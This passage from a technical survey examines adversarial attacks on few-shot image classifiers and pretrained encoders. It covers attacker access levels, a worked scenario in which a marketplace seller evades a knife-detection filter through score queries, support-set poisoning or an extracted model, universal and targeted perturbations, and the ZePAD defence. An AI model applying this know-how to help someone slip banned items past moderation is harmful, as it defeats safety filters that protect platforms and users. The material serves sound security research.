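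An attacker may know all, some or none of the support set, and may or may not be able to change part of it. Li and colleagues give the attacker no access to the support set. The attacker in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* sees the support set and replaces all the examples of one class with perturbed ones. Someone who contributes one photograph to a shared collection controls that example but may not see the others. Not seeing them makes poisoning harder to compute, because the objective Lai and colleagues give depends on the whole support set.

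Class names matter most with encoders such as CLIP, which embed text and images in the same space. If the attacker can use the encoder, they can aim a targeted attack at the embedding of "a photo of a knife" without seeing a support image. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, point out that knowing the other labels also helps, because the attacker can move the image away from them and towards the chosen one. With an encoder that accepts only images, the attacker mainly uses the names to decide what photographs to collect.

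The remaining unknowns are the form of the target's answer and the number of model calls. The toy classifier with two prototypes shows how much an attacker can learn from scores. It gives its query image a probability of 99.33% for class A and 0.67% for class B. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 5, which is exactly the margin m, because the head computes its probabilities from squared distances. If the attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1, the probabilities become 99.55% and 0.45% and the logarithm becomes 5.4, so the slope for that pixel is 0.4/0.1 = 4. Two more calls give slopes of −6 and −2 for the other two pixels. After four calls, the attacker has the full gradient of m with respect to the pixels without knowing W or the prototypes.

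Small changes to the interface can prevent this. If the service rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, raising the second or third pixel by 0.1 would leave them at 99% and 1%, and the attacker would learn nothing from either call. If it returned only labels, all four calls would return A. Fu and colleagues measured a similar difference when they used the correct encoder to train copies of classifiers on 50,000 of the classifiers' answers. On CIFAR-10, the copy agreed with the original on 98% of test images when the service returned scores and on 93% when it returned labels. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, agreement was 62% with scores and 28% with labels.

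### The SoK taxonomy and what few-shot learning adds

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete classification of black-box attacks on image classifiers. It sorts 164 attacks along four dimensions that describe the attacker's assumed access and resources.

- *Interactive access.* The attacker either can call the target before submitting the final image or has to submit it blind.
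- *Feedback.* If calls are possible, the target returns only the top label, the scores of the k most likely classes, or the scores of all classes.
- *Quality of auxiliary data.* The attacker's own data may overlap completely, partly or not at all with the data on which the target was trained. The overlap can be in the images or in the labels.
- *Quantity of auxiliary data.* The attacker either has enough data to train a useful model or doesn't.

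They treat access to pretrained models as an additional sub-dimension, because someone who downloads a model benefits from its training data without having the data.

Suya and colleagues found large gaps when they sorted attacks this way. They found only one earlier attack designed for top-k scores, although many commercial interfaces return them. They found none for an attacker with plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this probably the most relevant case in practice, since anyone can collect roughly similar images from the internet.

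In few-shot learning, the attacker's data may resemble the support set but not the encoder's training data, or the other way round. A seller of garden tools may have many photographs of the classes in the current task but know nothing about the encoder's training data, while a researcher with a copy of mini-ImageNet may have the encoder's training data but no photographs of those classes. The attacker also needs less data, because with a suitable public encoder, five images per class can be enough to build a working surrogate head.

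The taxonomy also doesn't list embeddings among the outputs a model can return, and Suya and colleagues explicitly exclude targets that the attacker may have poisoned. A description of a few-shot attack has to cover both possibilities and state whether the attacker can choose the support set for a call. On a service open to the public, an attacker can create an account, upload their own examples and see how the hidden encoder handles a task of their choosing, which an ordinary classifier with fixed categories doesn't allow.

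### Six settings, from full access to no calls

The table lists six settings, roughly from most to least access. Each row after the second assumes that the encoder is private.

| Setting | What the attacker can still compute | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Exact gradients of the task's loss for query images and, through the adaptation rule, for support images | Future query images, if the attacker poisons the support set |
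| Public encoder, unknown task | The embedding and exact Jacobian of any image; feature attacks; perturbations that work on practice tasks built from the attacker's own images | The real prototypes and class boundaries |
| Service returns embeddings | Distances between any images the attacker submits; an estimate of the Jacobian; the prototypes, if the attacker knows the support images | Exact gradients, and the task if the support set is secret |
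| Service returns scores | How close an image is to changing class; an estimate of the task's gradient at the pixels | The embeddings and prototypes |
| Service returns labels | Whether an image has crossed a boundary and, after many calls, roughly where the boundary runs | The distance to the boundary from any single answer |
| No calls | Exact gradients on a surrogate | Whether the perturbation works on the target |

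The order is approximate, because an attacker with a public encoder has exact gradients but may know nothing about the task, while one who receives scores can observe the real task but has to estimate gradients. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supports ranking the public encoder higher, since attacks that used only the encoder beat a strong black-box attack that was allowed many calls to the model. *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has access to the encoder but not to its training data, knows nothing about the later tasks, and uses a single perturbation for all query images.

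Attackers can also combine rows, for example by using a public encoder to design a perturbation and the service's labels to check it. An attacker in any row may also control support images, because someone can contribute an example without having any other access to the system.

### Whether returned embeddings count as black-box

Researchers who attack embedding services generally call them black-box. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder that customers can call but not inspect. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), a study of text embeddings, calls any commercial embedding interface a "black-box query oracle", since the attacker sees neither gradients nor internal activations. These services match NIST's definitions less well, because NIST's description of model access covers labels and confidences, and NIST lists knowledge of the feature representation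 among the common gray-box assumptions.

The term "black-box" covers both how much of the model is hidden and how much information each answer gives the attacker. An interface that returns embeddings hides the weights as well as one that returns labels, but each answer gives the attacker far more information. A 5-way classifier that returns probabilities gives four independent numbers per call, since the five must add up to one, while an encoder typically returns hundreds.

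If the service in the toy case returned embeddings instead of scores, an attacker could recover W with the same four calls that recovered the gradient. Raising each pixel in turn would show how both numbers in the embedding change, which gives one column of W per pixel. W is more useful than the gradient recovered from scores because it works for every task, not just the current pair of prototypes. With a deep encoder, calls around one image would reveal only the Jacobian at that image. But an attacker who also knows the support images and the adaptation rule can embed those images, rebuild the head of a prototypical network exactly, and estimate only the encoder's gradients.

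Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker can do with embeddings alone. They assigned a random wrong label to each of 50 photographs and searched for perturbations that would produce those labels, with ε = 16/255 and at most 100,000 calls per image. The attack succeeded on 30% of the photographs with Titan, or 42% when the search started from perturbations made on public encoders. Against two open encoders treated as black boxes, it succeeded on 98% and 100%. The search used each returned embedding only to calculate its similarity to the labels, discarding most of the information in it, so the Titan results are a poor guide to the most an attacker could achieve with embeddings.

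We can reasonably call these attacks black-box with respect to the weights if we keep their results separate from those obtained with scores or labels. An attacker may also obtain embeddings without calling the model. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* notes that applications store embeddings in databases and caches, from which someone could steal them. In a prototypical network, stolen support embeddings would reveal the prototypes.

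### A worked specification

Suppose an online marketplace bans knives and uses a classifier to sort sellers' photographs into five categories, one of which is knives. It built the classifier on a service where customers upload five labelled images per class. Sellers can check a photograph on the marketplace's website before listing an item, and one seller wants to list a knife.

Microsoft's Custom Vision has a similar interface. In documentation from mid-2025, Microsoft required at least five labelled images per class, recommended 50 or more, and limited free accounts to 10,000 predictions a month. *Custom Vision Prediction 3.1* shows that the service returns a probability for each predicted class. The specification below borrows these features, and the rest is invented.

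| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | A photograph of a knife gets any of the other four labels |
| What the seller can change | Their own photograph, by at most 8/255 per pixel value |
| Encoder | Frozen, with secret weights, architecture and training data |
| Adaptation rule | Prototypes, as the service's documentation explains |
| Support set | 25 images that the seller can neither see nor change |
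| Class names | Known |
| Answer | A probability for each class |
| Model calls | 10,000 a month |
| Seller's own resources | Thousands of product photographs and several public encoders |
| Measure of success | The share of knife photographs that pass, compared with the share that pass unaltered |

The seller can use the scores to search for a perturbation, but testing one pixel value at a time, as in the toy case, would take too many calls. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so estimating a single gradient would use up nearly 20 months of calls. Random search needs far fewer. In a test on ordinary classifiers, Suya and colleagues found that one such method, the Square Attack, needed an average of 2,317 calls per image, or 117 when they first tried perturbations made on four surrogate models. At those rates, the seller could attack about four photographs a month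 without surrogates, or 85 with them if the surrogates resembled the target as closely as they did in that test.

If the service returned only the top label, the seller's search would be much weaker. In the targeted attacks that Suya and colleagues compared, the best label-only method succeeded on 20% of images within 10,000 calls, while methods with access to all the scores succeeded on nearly all images. The seller's task is somewhat easier because any of four wrong labels will do.

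If the encoder were public, the seller could collect five photographs of each class, build substitute prototypes and run PGD through the real encoder, using calls only to check the results. Even if the marketplace did not reveal which public encoder it used, the seller could run the test by Fu and colleagues on six candidates with 310 of the month's 10,000 calls.

The 25 support images would be of little use to the seller if the encoder were secret, because the seller could not compute their embeddings. If the encoder were public, the seller could use the images to compute the exact prototypes and then run a white-box attack.

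Suppose instead that the marketplace takes its examples from old listings, and one of the five knife images, which contributes a fifth of the knife prototype, belongs to the seller. The seller could perturb that image before the marketplace collects it, hoping that the classifier will later accept unaltered photographs of knives. The marketplace's classifier does not exist yet, so the seller cannot test the poisoned image on it, but they could open their own account on the service and test the image in their own support set. Each trial would require a training run, which services also limit. Microsoft's free tier listed two projects and 20 training iterations.

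Microsoft offers "compact" models that customers can export and run on their own devices. If the marketplace put such a model in its phone app and the seller extracted the file, the seller would have the encoder and the head, and could run PGD on their own computer with no call limit.

If the marketplace removed the checking page, the seller could still learn whether a photograph passed by submitting a listing and seeing whether it was accepted. A seller who can tolerate some rejected listings would therefore still have a label-only interface, with each call using one listing, and would not have to make the perturbation on a surrogate.

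## Attacks with a public encoder and an unknown task

The marketplace seller knew the names of the five classes, so they could use a public encoder to build substitute prototypes and attack those. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who has the encoder but doesn't know its training data or the later task, and so has no classifier to attack. This attacker computes one universal perturbation in advance, meant to disrupt any few-shot classifier built on the encoder, and leaves the support images clean.

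### Why an older attack loses its effect

Hu and colleagues started from Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), a 2018 method for ordinary classifiers. GAP trains a network, the generator g, to turn a vector of random numbers z into a perturbation δ = g(z). The attacker adds δ to many images, passes them through the target, and adjusts the generator's weights to minimise

L = −log H(f(x + δ), y),

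where f(x + δ) is the target's output, y is the correct label, and H is the cross-entropy, which grows as the target gives the correct label less probability. A smaller L therefore means a worse classifier.

In the original GAP paper, the attack succeeded 89.43% of the time on average against three ordinary classifiers. Hu and colleagues used it on few-shot models trained on mini-ImageNet, giving the attacker only images from CIFAR-FS. Against a model that fits a new classifier to a pre-trained encoder for each task, GAP succeeded 47.71% of the time on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 40.94% on 5-shot tasks. Against ANIL, a variant of MAML that adapts only the last layer, its success rates were 66.47% and 64.23%. GAP could not produce a perturbation for prototypical networks because its loss needs a fixed classifier, which they don't have.

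The raw figures overstate the drop. The three ordinary classifiers are types that normally sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where random answers are wrong 99.9% of the time, compared with 80% in a 5-way task. Relative to those levels, GAP's score fell from about 90% to 60% with one shot and 51% with five.

Hu and colleagues blame two changes between the attacker's computation and the later task. In *task shift*, the numbers of classes and examples change, which also changes the classifier. In *semantic shift*, the images and categories change.

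With the toy encoder, task shift can make a perturbation useless. The perturbation ε(−1, +1, +1), which flipped a label between the prototypes (2, 0) and (0, 3), adds (0, 2ε) to the embedding of every image. If a later task has prototypes at (0, 1) and (3, 1), the perturbation changes no labels, because the prototypes differ only in the first number and the perturbation shifts only the second.

Hu and colleagues measured task shift by building tasks from the 64 classes used to train the encoder, with 5 to 64 classes per task and 1 to 20 examples of each class. The attack succeeded less often as the tasks became less like the original 64-way problem. Some of this decline comes from having fewer classes, because random answers are wrong 98.4% of the time with 64 classes but only 80% with five. Even an attack that destroyed all the information in an image would therefore seem weaker on tasks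 with fewer classes. In a separate test of semantic shift, success fell as the attacker's images or the later task's images became less like mini-ImageNet. This result is easier to interpret because the number of classes stayed the same.

### Building a perturbation from proxy tasks

The final attack by Hu and colleagues replaces the unknown task with many *proxy tasks*, which the attacker makes from their own labelled images. Each round of training has four steps.

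1. Draw a 5-way 1-shot task from the attacker's images.
2. Pass its support images through the public encoder and compute a prototype for each class.
3. Add the current perturbation to the query images and measure how well the prototypes still classify them.
4. Adjust the generator to make that classification worse.

They developed this design in stages and tested each stage on the same target, a 12-layer network trained on mini-ImageNet. The attacker's images came from CIFAR-FS, and each pixel value could change by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

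| Stage | Loss | 1-shot success | 5-shot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained 64-way classifier | −H | 65.07% | 61.73% |
| New linear classifier for each proxy task | −H | 70.87% | 68.87% |
| Prototypes for each proxy task | −H | 80.04% | 77.69% |
| Prototypes, with a logarithm | −log H | 80.72% | 78.35% |
| Prototypes, with a logarithm and smoothed labels | −log H, softened y | 81.56% | 79.00% |

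The first stage attacks the encoder's original 64-way classifier, f_bc, using the loss L = −H(f_bc(f_e(x + g(z))), y), where f_e is the encoder. This stage addresses neither shift, but it already beats GAP by 17 points on the same target. It differs from GAP only in the generator and the form of the loss, so about half of the final attack's 34-point lead over GAP does not come from proxy tasks.

The formula for this stage takes y from CIFAR-FS, but f_bc can predict only mini-ImageNet classes, and Hu and colleagues do not explain how they matched the labels. If they did not match them, the generator was pushing images away from arbitrary classes, and the baseline was weaker than it needed to be.

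The second stage replaces f_bc in the loss with a linear classifier f_pc, trained separately for each proxy task on that task's clean support images. The generator can then no longer exploit the boundaries of one classifier and has to find a perturbation that moves embeddings across the boundaries of many tasks. This change added 5.8 points with one shot and 7.1 with five.

The third stage is meant to deal with semantic shift. As a check, Hu and colleagues first let the attacker build linear proxy tasks from the encoder's real training images, which a real attacker would not have. Success with one shot rose from 70.87% to 76.75%, so the choice of images mattered. They argue that an encoder already makes unfamiliar images look somewhat like its training images, and that a linear classifier trained on the attacker's labels undoes this. They therefore replaced it with prototypes c_k and the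 probability

p(y = k | x) = exp(cos(f_e(x), c_k)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f_e(x), c_j)).

With prototypes and CIFAR-FS images, the attack scored 80.04%, better than the linear version did with the real training images.

The labels may not fully explain this gain, since prototypes also depend on labels, which determine which support images are averaged. Bounding the loss could help by itself. The formula as printed has no scaling factor, so in a 5-way task the probability of the correct class always lies between about 3.3% and 64.9%, and the cross-entropy can't exceed about 3.4. With a linear classifier, the cross-entropy has no such limit, so the generator can lower its own loss by pushing a few images very far while leaving others correctly classified.

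The last two changes, the logarithm and smoothed labels, are small. With the logarithm, raising the cross-entropy from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 2 to 4, so the same increase counts for less when the loss is already high. Smoothed labels give the correct class slightly less than full weight and divide the rest among the other classes, which makes the generator depend less on the exact proxy labels. The proxy tasks only need to have roughly the right shape.

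### What an 80% success rate means

Hu and colleagues give no formula for the success rate and describe it only as how often the perturbation fools the classifier. This could mean the error rate under attack or the share of images whose predicted label changes. They also do not report accuracy without the attack, which matters a great deal for weak attacks. The frozen-encoder classifier of Tian and colleagues misclassified about 20% of clean 5-shot mini-ImageNet queries. If the classifier attacked here had a similar clean error rate and success means the error rate under attack, ordinary mistakes could account for about half of GAP's 40.94%.

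For strong attacks, the two definitions have nearly the same maximum. If the perturbation hides the true class completely, accuracy in a balanced 5-way task falls to the chance level of 20%, an error rate of 80%. If the classifier's predictions on clean images were evenly spread across the classes, 80% of labels would also change.

Hu and colleagues' best scores are close to this level. The highest in any setting is 81.63%, and many others lie between 78% and 80%. The attack can thus reduce a 5-way classifier to guessing but hardly goes further, whereas white-box attacks on individual query images can reach an error rate of 100%. In the toy case, a large enough shift of (0, 2ε) causes class A's images to be labeled B, but class B's images are still labeled B, so accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance for two classes.

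This kind of attack would suit someone who wants to break a service, but it would be risky for the seller with the knife. If every perturbed photograph got the same label, the knife would pass unless that label was "knife", and the seller could not choose the label.

### AdvEncoder and other attacks on the embedding

An attacker who doesn't know the later task can use proxy tasks or disturb the embedding directly. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach with AdvEncoder, which has a three-term loss. Hu and colleagues later adopted AdvEncoder's generator.

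- The first makes a perturbed image's embedding less similar to the embedding of its own clean version than to those of other clean images.
- The second rewards changes to the image's high frequencies, which carry fine texture. Zhou and colleagues include it because a large move in embedding space can still end inside the same class, and they expect changes of texture to cross class boundaries more reliably.
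- The third keeps the perturbation small.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 18-layer encoders trained with 14 methods, almost all of which learn without labels. The attacks could change the input by up to 10/255. For encoders trained on ImageNet, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 66.88% to 83.02%, depending on the training method. These averages combine datasets with different numbers of classes, so they have no single chance level.

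They also tried a visible patch covering 3% of the image. When CIFAR-10 supplied both the attacker's images and the later task, the patch succeeded against the ImageNet encoders between 88.17% and 92.01% of the time. Random answers on CIFAR-10's ten classes are wrong 90% of the time, so this attack's success rate is also about what chance would give.

The next table compares the attacks on 5-way 1-shot tasks. The encoders have 12 layers, and the attacker's data is CIFAR-FS. Tiered-ImageNet is a larger dataset related to mini-ImageNet, and DN4 is a metric-based method that compares parts of images.

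| Few-shot model | Encoder's training data | GAP | AdvEncoder | Proxy prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier on a pre-trained encoder | mini-ImageNet | 47.71% | 76.68% | 81.56% |
| ANIL | mini-ImageNet | 66.47% | 68.51% | 77.84% |
| R2-D2 | mini-ImageNet | not applicable | 59.10% | 70.34% |
| Prototypical network | mini-ImageNet | not applicable | 66.63% | 69.03% |
| DN4 | mini-ImageNet | not applicable | 72.85% | 73.31% |
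| New classifier on a pre-trained encoder | tiered-ImageNet | 49.72% | 75.99% | 76.03% |
| Prototypical network | tiered-ImageNet | not applicable | 60.23% | 76.73% |

Hu and colleagues measure their advertised gain of over 16% against their own first stage. Their lead over AdvEncoder ranges from almost zero to more than 16 points, depending on the model.

They also trained their generator with losses that use no proxy tasks. On the target in the first row, reducing the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed embeddings succeeded 79.32% of the time, about two points less than the full method. Using squared Euclidean distance instead succeeded 64.19% of the time. Proxy tasks were therefore not essential on this target, although scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a better attack to score higher.

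Pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP), a 2022 method by Ban and Dong, target an encoder's inner layers instead. According to Zhou and colleagues, PAP raises the activations of the lower layers and depends heavily on the encoder's training data. They compared PAP with AdvEncoder on STL10, another ten-class set of photographs. On average over six encoders, the best of three PAP versions succeeded 42% of the time and AdvEncoder 56%. PAP also did poorly on Hu and colleagues' few-shot tasks. With CIFAR-FS images and one shot, it scored between 37.70% and 44.52% on three models, while proxy prototypes scored between 69.03% and 81.56% on the same models.

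### Different data, same encoder

Hu and colleagues repeated their attack with proxy images that look nothing like those in mini-ImageNet. They tested it on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks against the model that fits a new classifier to a pre-trained encoder. The attack succeeded 81.17% of the time with photographs of birds, 79.99% with traffic signs and 76.32% with handwritten characters. It had succeeded 81.56% of the time with CIFAR-FS images. They also made the perturbation from mini-ImageNet images and tested it on tasks built from the other datasets, where it succeeded 79.22% of the time on birds, 80.29% on signs and 76.44% on characters. On characters, GAP succeeded only 20.09% of the time and AdvEncoder 64.41%.

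Semantic shift still affects attacks on some models. Against an 18-layer prototypical network trained on mini-ImageNet, the 1-shot attack scored 60.02% with CIFAR-FS proxy images and 76.09% with the encoder's real training images. Against a 12-layer R2-D2 model, the same change raised the score from 70.34% to 77.22%. The score barely changed against the model used in the ablation (81.56% and 81.63%), where it was already at the ceiling.

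In all these experiments, the attacker computes the perturbation through the same encoder that later processes the query images. The results for 12-layer and 18-layer networks come from separate perturbations, each made for the network it attacks. "Transferability" in the paper therefore means transfer to new classes, new images and new heads. None of its tables includes results for a perturbation made on one encoder and applied to another, which Zhou and colleagues did test.

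### Steering images to a chosen label

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of controlling the label without knowing the task. The attacker picks any photograph as the *threat image* x_t and changes other images until the encoder E gives them nearly the same embedding as x_t. A later classifier should then give the changed images the same label as the threat image.

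A generator G produces a separate perturbation for each image, so x_adv = x + G(x). Training minimises

L = 2‖E(x_adv) − E(x_t)‖ + ‖x_adv − x‖.

The first term is the objective of a targeted feature attack, which moves the perturbed image's embedding toward the threat image's embedding. The second term limits the visible change. Once trained, the generator produces each perturbation in one pass, so PGD is unnecessary.

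The toy classifier shows how closely an attack image must match the threat image's embedding. If the threat image has the embedding (1.5, 1), the boundary between A and B is about 0.69 away, so every image whose embedding is within 0.69 of (1.5, 1) gets the label A. A threat image near a boundary is a poor target, and an attacker who doesn't know the task can't tell where the boundaries are.

Lei and colleagues tested ten 18-layer encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They counted an attack as successful only when the perturbed image got the same label as the threat image, so in a balanced ten-class task, random answers would succeed 10% of the time. The table gives averages over the ten encoders. Animals-10 is a set of photographs of ten kinds of animal.

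| Attacker's images | Later task: CIFAR-10 | Later task: STL10 | Later task: Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
| STL10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animals-10 | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

The averages conceal some failures. With CIFAR-10 images and Animals-10 as the later task, success was 98.25% against one encoder and 21.20% against another.

When both datasets were CIFAR-10, the classifiers' accuracy fell to 10.21%, roughly chance, even though the attacker controlled essentially every label. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether an attack scrambles the labels or chooses them. The 80% success rates that Hu and colleagues report don't show this either, and their paper offers no evidence that the attacker could choose the labels.

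Steering seems to need a separate perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one shared perturbation, using Animals-10 as the attacker's images, average success over seven encoders fell from nearly 100% to 34.94% on CIFAR-10, 76.08% on STL10 and 9.13% on Animals-10. The choice of distance measure also mattered. Cosine distance, which worked well for Hu and colleagues in untargeted attacks, gave success rates of 100% against some encoders and 0% against others. It compares only the direction of embeddings, so an embedding can match the target's direction and still be far from it.

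Fine-tuning the encoder for the later task offered little protection. After six of the encoders were fine-tuned on STL10, the attack's average success rate was at least 99% on five and 84.26% on the sixth. On a version of CLIP, the success rate was between 67.67% and 100% across nine combinations of datasets. On encoders other than the one used to make the attack, it ranged from 3.61% to 99.87%.

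The paper gives no value for ε, so its results are hard to compare with those of attacks limited to 10/255. It also claims to be the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, although Zhang and colleagues had already steered image embeddings towards chosen labels in 2023. Its classifiers learned from full datasets rather than a few examples. Matching embeddings should work just as well on a frozen few-shot encoder, but perhaps not with MAML or CNAPs, which adapt the encoder.

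### Defending a public encoder

Three of the same researchers had published a defence called ZePAD in February 2026, in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026). The user runs three encoders side by side, each with its own classification head, instead of relying on one public encoder.

Two of the encoders are public and were trained by different methods. The user fine-tunes them on attacked images, with a loss that penalises wrong labels and changes in the pattern of distances between embeddings. The third encoder is private, and the user trains it on clean local data to preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

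ZePAD then averages the three heads' probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions. A prediction whose highest probability is m has a weight proportional to m · exp(3(m − 0.5)), so one with m = 0.9 counts about six times as much as one with m = 0.5. Lei and colleagues expect the private encoder to be more confident on clean images and the two fine-tuned encoders to be more confident on attacked images.

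ZePAD was tested mainly against AdvEncoder, using perturbations of up to 10/255 made on one of the public encoders. These are average accuracies for 11 encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

| Fine-tuning data | Later task | Clean, before and after | Attacked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 93.34%, 93.57% | 22.41%, 78.27% |
| SVHN | SVHN | 66.41%, 94.59% | 13.11%, 86.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL10 | 82.63%, 84.86% | 52.03%, 73.19% |
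| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 79.18%, 83.30% | 17.22%, 55.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 66.41%, 77.12% | 13.11%, 59.47% |

On STL10, with an encoder trained on ImageNet, ZePAD scored 82.07% on clean images and 73.26% under the AdvEncoder attack, compared with 68.69% and 62.28% for Gen-AF, an earlier defence that fine-tunes a single encoder. The claim of "zero sacrifice" is nearly right on average, but clean accuracy dropped in some cases, by as much as 6.25 points. Raising the perturbation limit from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced ZePAD's accuracy under attack from 79.46% to 57.75%, averaged over five encoders.

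In an ablation on Animals-10, removing the private encoder lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.01%. Accuracy under attack fell only slightly, from 74.71% to 72.47%. The private encoder therefore makes up for the clean accuracy lost to the other two parts, which provide most of the robustness. A few-shot user would struggle to supply a private encoder, because 25 labelled photographs aren't enough to train one. They would have to train it on other data, as in the last three rows of the table, where the protection is weaker. Lei and colleagues did not test any few-shot tasks.

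They also report results for a "white-box" attacker, who has both public encoders but not the private one. On four of six datasets, average accuracy was higher against this attacker than against the one with a single encoder, for example 89.10% compared with 86.97% on SVHN. The two tests used different sets of encoders, but an attacker with more access should not do less damage, so AdvEncoder probably did not make full use of the extra encoder. A stronger test would run PGD on each image through all three encoders and the weighting rule. The targeted attack, which also adapts its perturbation to each image, would also be a useful test, but neither paper tries it against ZePAD.

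## Transfer from one encoder to another

An attacker who can download the encoder doesn't need a perturbation to transfer to a different one. But if the service keeps its weights secret, the marketplace seller can compute the perturbation only on a surrogate, such as one of the public encoders, and has to submit the photograph without knowing how the real encoder will respond. From here on, the attacker perturbs query images and the support images stay clean. Poisoned support images also have to remain effective after the learning step, so their transfer is a separate problem.

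### How much of a transferred step survives

Let g_t be the gradient of the target's margin at the pixels and g_s the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker can compute only g_s, so they take the step δ = −ε · sign(g_s). If the target's margin is roughly linear within the ε box, the step changes it by

g_t · δ = −ε · g_t · sign(g_s).

The best possible step, −ε · sign(g_t), lowers the margin by ε‖g_t‖₁, where ‖g_t‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The transferred step therefore keeps this fraction of the white-box attack's strength:

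r = g_t · sign(g_s) / ‖g_t‖₁.

In the toy classifier, g_t is (4, −6, −2) and its absolute slopes add to 12. A surrogate whose gradient has the signs (1, −1, 1) gives 4 + 6 − 2 = 8, so r is 8/12. This is the earlier step with one wrong sign, which still flipped the label but needed a larger ε. A surrogate with the signs (1, 1, 1) gives 4 − 6 − 2 = −4, so the margin rises by 4ε and the attack makes the image look more like its true class.

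The surrogate doesn't have to get the sizes of the slopes right, because the step uses only their signs, but a sign matters more at a pixel where the target's slope is larger. If s is the share of the target's total slope that lies at pixels where the surrogate has the right sign, then r = 2s − 1. In the first case, the surrogate has the right sign at the first two pixels, which carry 10/12 of the slope. In the second, it has the right sign only at the first pixel, which carries 4/12. The attack helps the attacker whenever s is above one half.

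A transferred step needs 1/r times the ε of a white-box step. If a white-box step would flip a label at 1/255, a surrogate with r = 1/8 can flip it at 8/255, which requires the right signs on only 56% of the slope. Even a poor surrogate can therefore work when the target is very fragile. Adversarial training removes much of this fragility, so a hardened few-shot model will probably resist transferred attacks better than its white-box scores suggest.

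Wrong signs can come from the encoder or the head. Suppose the surrogate computes the same two numbers as the toy encoder but outputs the second at half its size. The same support images now give the prototypes (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). Recomputing the squared distances gives the margin slopes of (4, −1.5, 2.5) at the pixels, with signs (1, −1, 1). The surrogate has the same information about the image as the target, but its attack still loses a third of its strength. The third pixel raises both numbers, which have opposite effects on the margin, and the scale of the outputs determines which effect is larger.

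### A rotated encoder makes the same decisions

Two separately trained encoders need not represent the same property of an image in the same coordinates, so their embeddings can look unrelated even if the networks respond to images alike. This difference in coordinates can't explain failed transfer on its own.

Let R be a rotation or reflection, and let a second encoder output f̃(x) = R f(x). Its prototypes are averages of rotated embeddings, so they are rotated too: c̃ₖ = R cₖ. Rotations preserve distances, which gives

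‖f̃(x) − c̃ₖ‖ = ‖R(f(x) − cₖ)‖ = ‖f(x) − cₖ‖.

For every image, clean or perturbed, the two classifiers output the same probabilities and have the same gradients with respect to the pixels, so r = 1 and every perturbation transfers perfectly.

A quarter turn of the toy embeddings, from (f₁, f₂) to (f₂, −f₁), moves the query image from (1.5, 1) to (1, −1.5), A's prototype to (0, −2) and B's to (3, 0). Every coordinate changes, but the squared distances from the query to A's and B's prototypes are still 1.25 and 6.25.

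Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a related result for networks that end in a linear readout, with output w · φ(x). They compare such a network with one that has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, for any invertible matrix Q. The two matrices cancel, so the networks compute the same function and any change to the input harms both equally. Prototypes need a stricter condition, because the few-shot head is rebuilt from distances between representations and has no readout that compensates for Q. Halving one coordinate of the representation, for example, is invertible but changes those distances.

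The same researchers contrast this with adding a vector directly to a network's internal representation. If Q is a random rotation, the harm to the second network averages zero, and half the time the vector helps that network instead. Their formula implies that with 512 dimensions, a common embedding size, the typical effect on the second network, whether harmful or helpful, is about 3.5% as large as the harm to the first.

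This second result doesn't apply to ordinary feature attacks, because the attacker submits pixels to the few-shot service, but it does apply when an attacker steals prototypes from the target and tries to use them with a surrogate. Suppose the target is the rotated toy encoder and the attacker steals B's prototype, (3, 0). On the unrotated surrogate, (3, 0) lies close to A's prototype at (2, 0), so steering the image there moves it deeper into class A. The attacker needs a photograph of class B instead of a stolen vector, because the surrogate can embed a photograph in its own coordinates.

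Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten networks with identical architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They optimised one shared perturbation to push 20 images of one class into another. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the networks used to make them, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to inner layers mostly failed to transfer, though they occasionally succeeded at the first layer. These are easy conditions for pixel attacks, since the networks shared their architecture, data and classes. The perturbations were also large. Their limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is about eight times 8/255.

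When a pixel attack built on one encoder fails on another, either the encoders' outputs must depend on the pixels in different ways, or the heads must weight those outputs differently.

### Where the linear argument stops

The fraction r uses the target's gradient at the original image only. The exact change in the margin depends on the gradient along the whole path from the original to the perturbed image:

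m(x + δ) − m(x) = ∫₀¹ g_t(x + sδ) · δ ds.

Here s runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the perturbed one. In a deep network the gradient can change direction between the two, so a step with a good r can stop making progress, and a step with a poor r can still do damage. PGD makes the comparison harder because it recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, and so follows bends in the surrogate's loss that the target may not share. With more than two classes, each wrong class also has its own margin. An untargeted attack succeeds when any of these margins falls below zero, but a targeted attack has to make one particular class win, which leaves less room for error in the surrogate.

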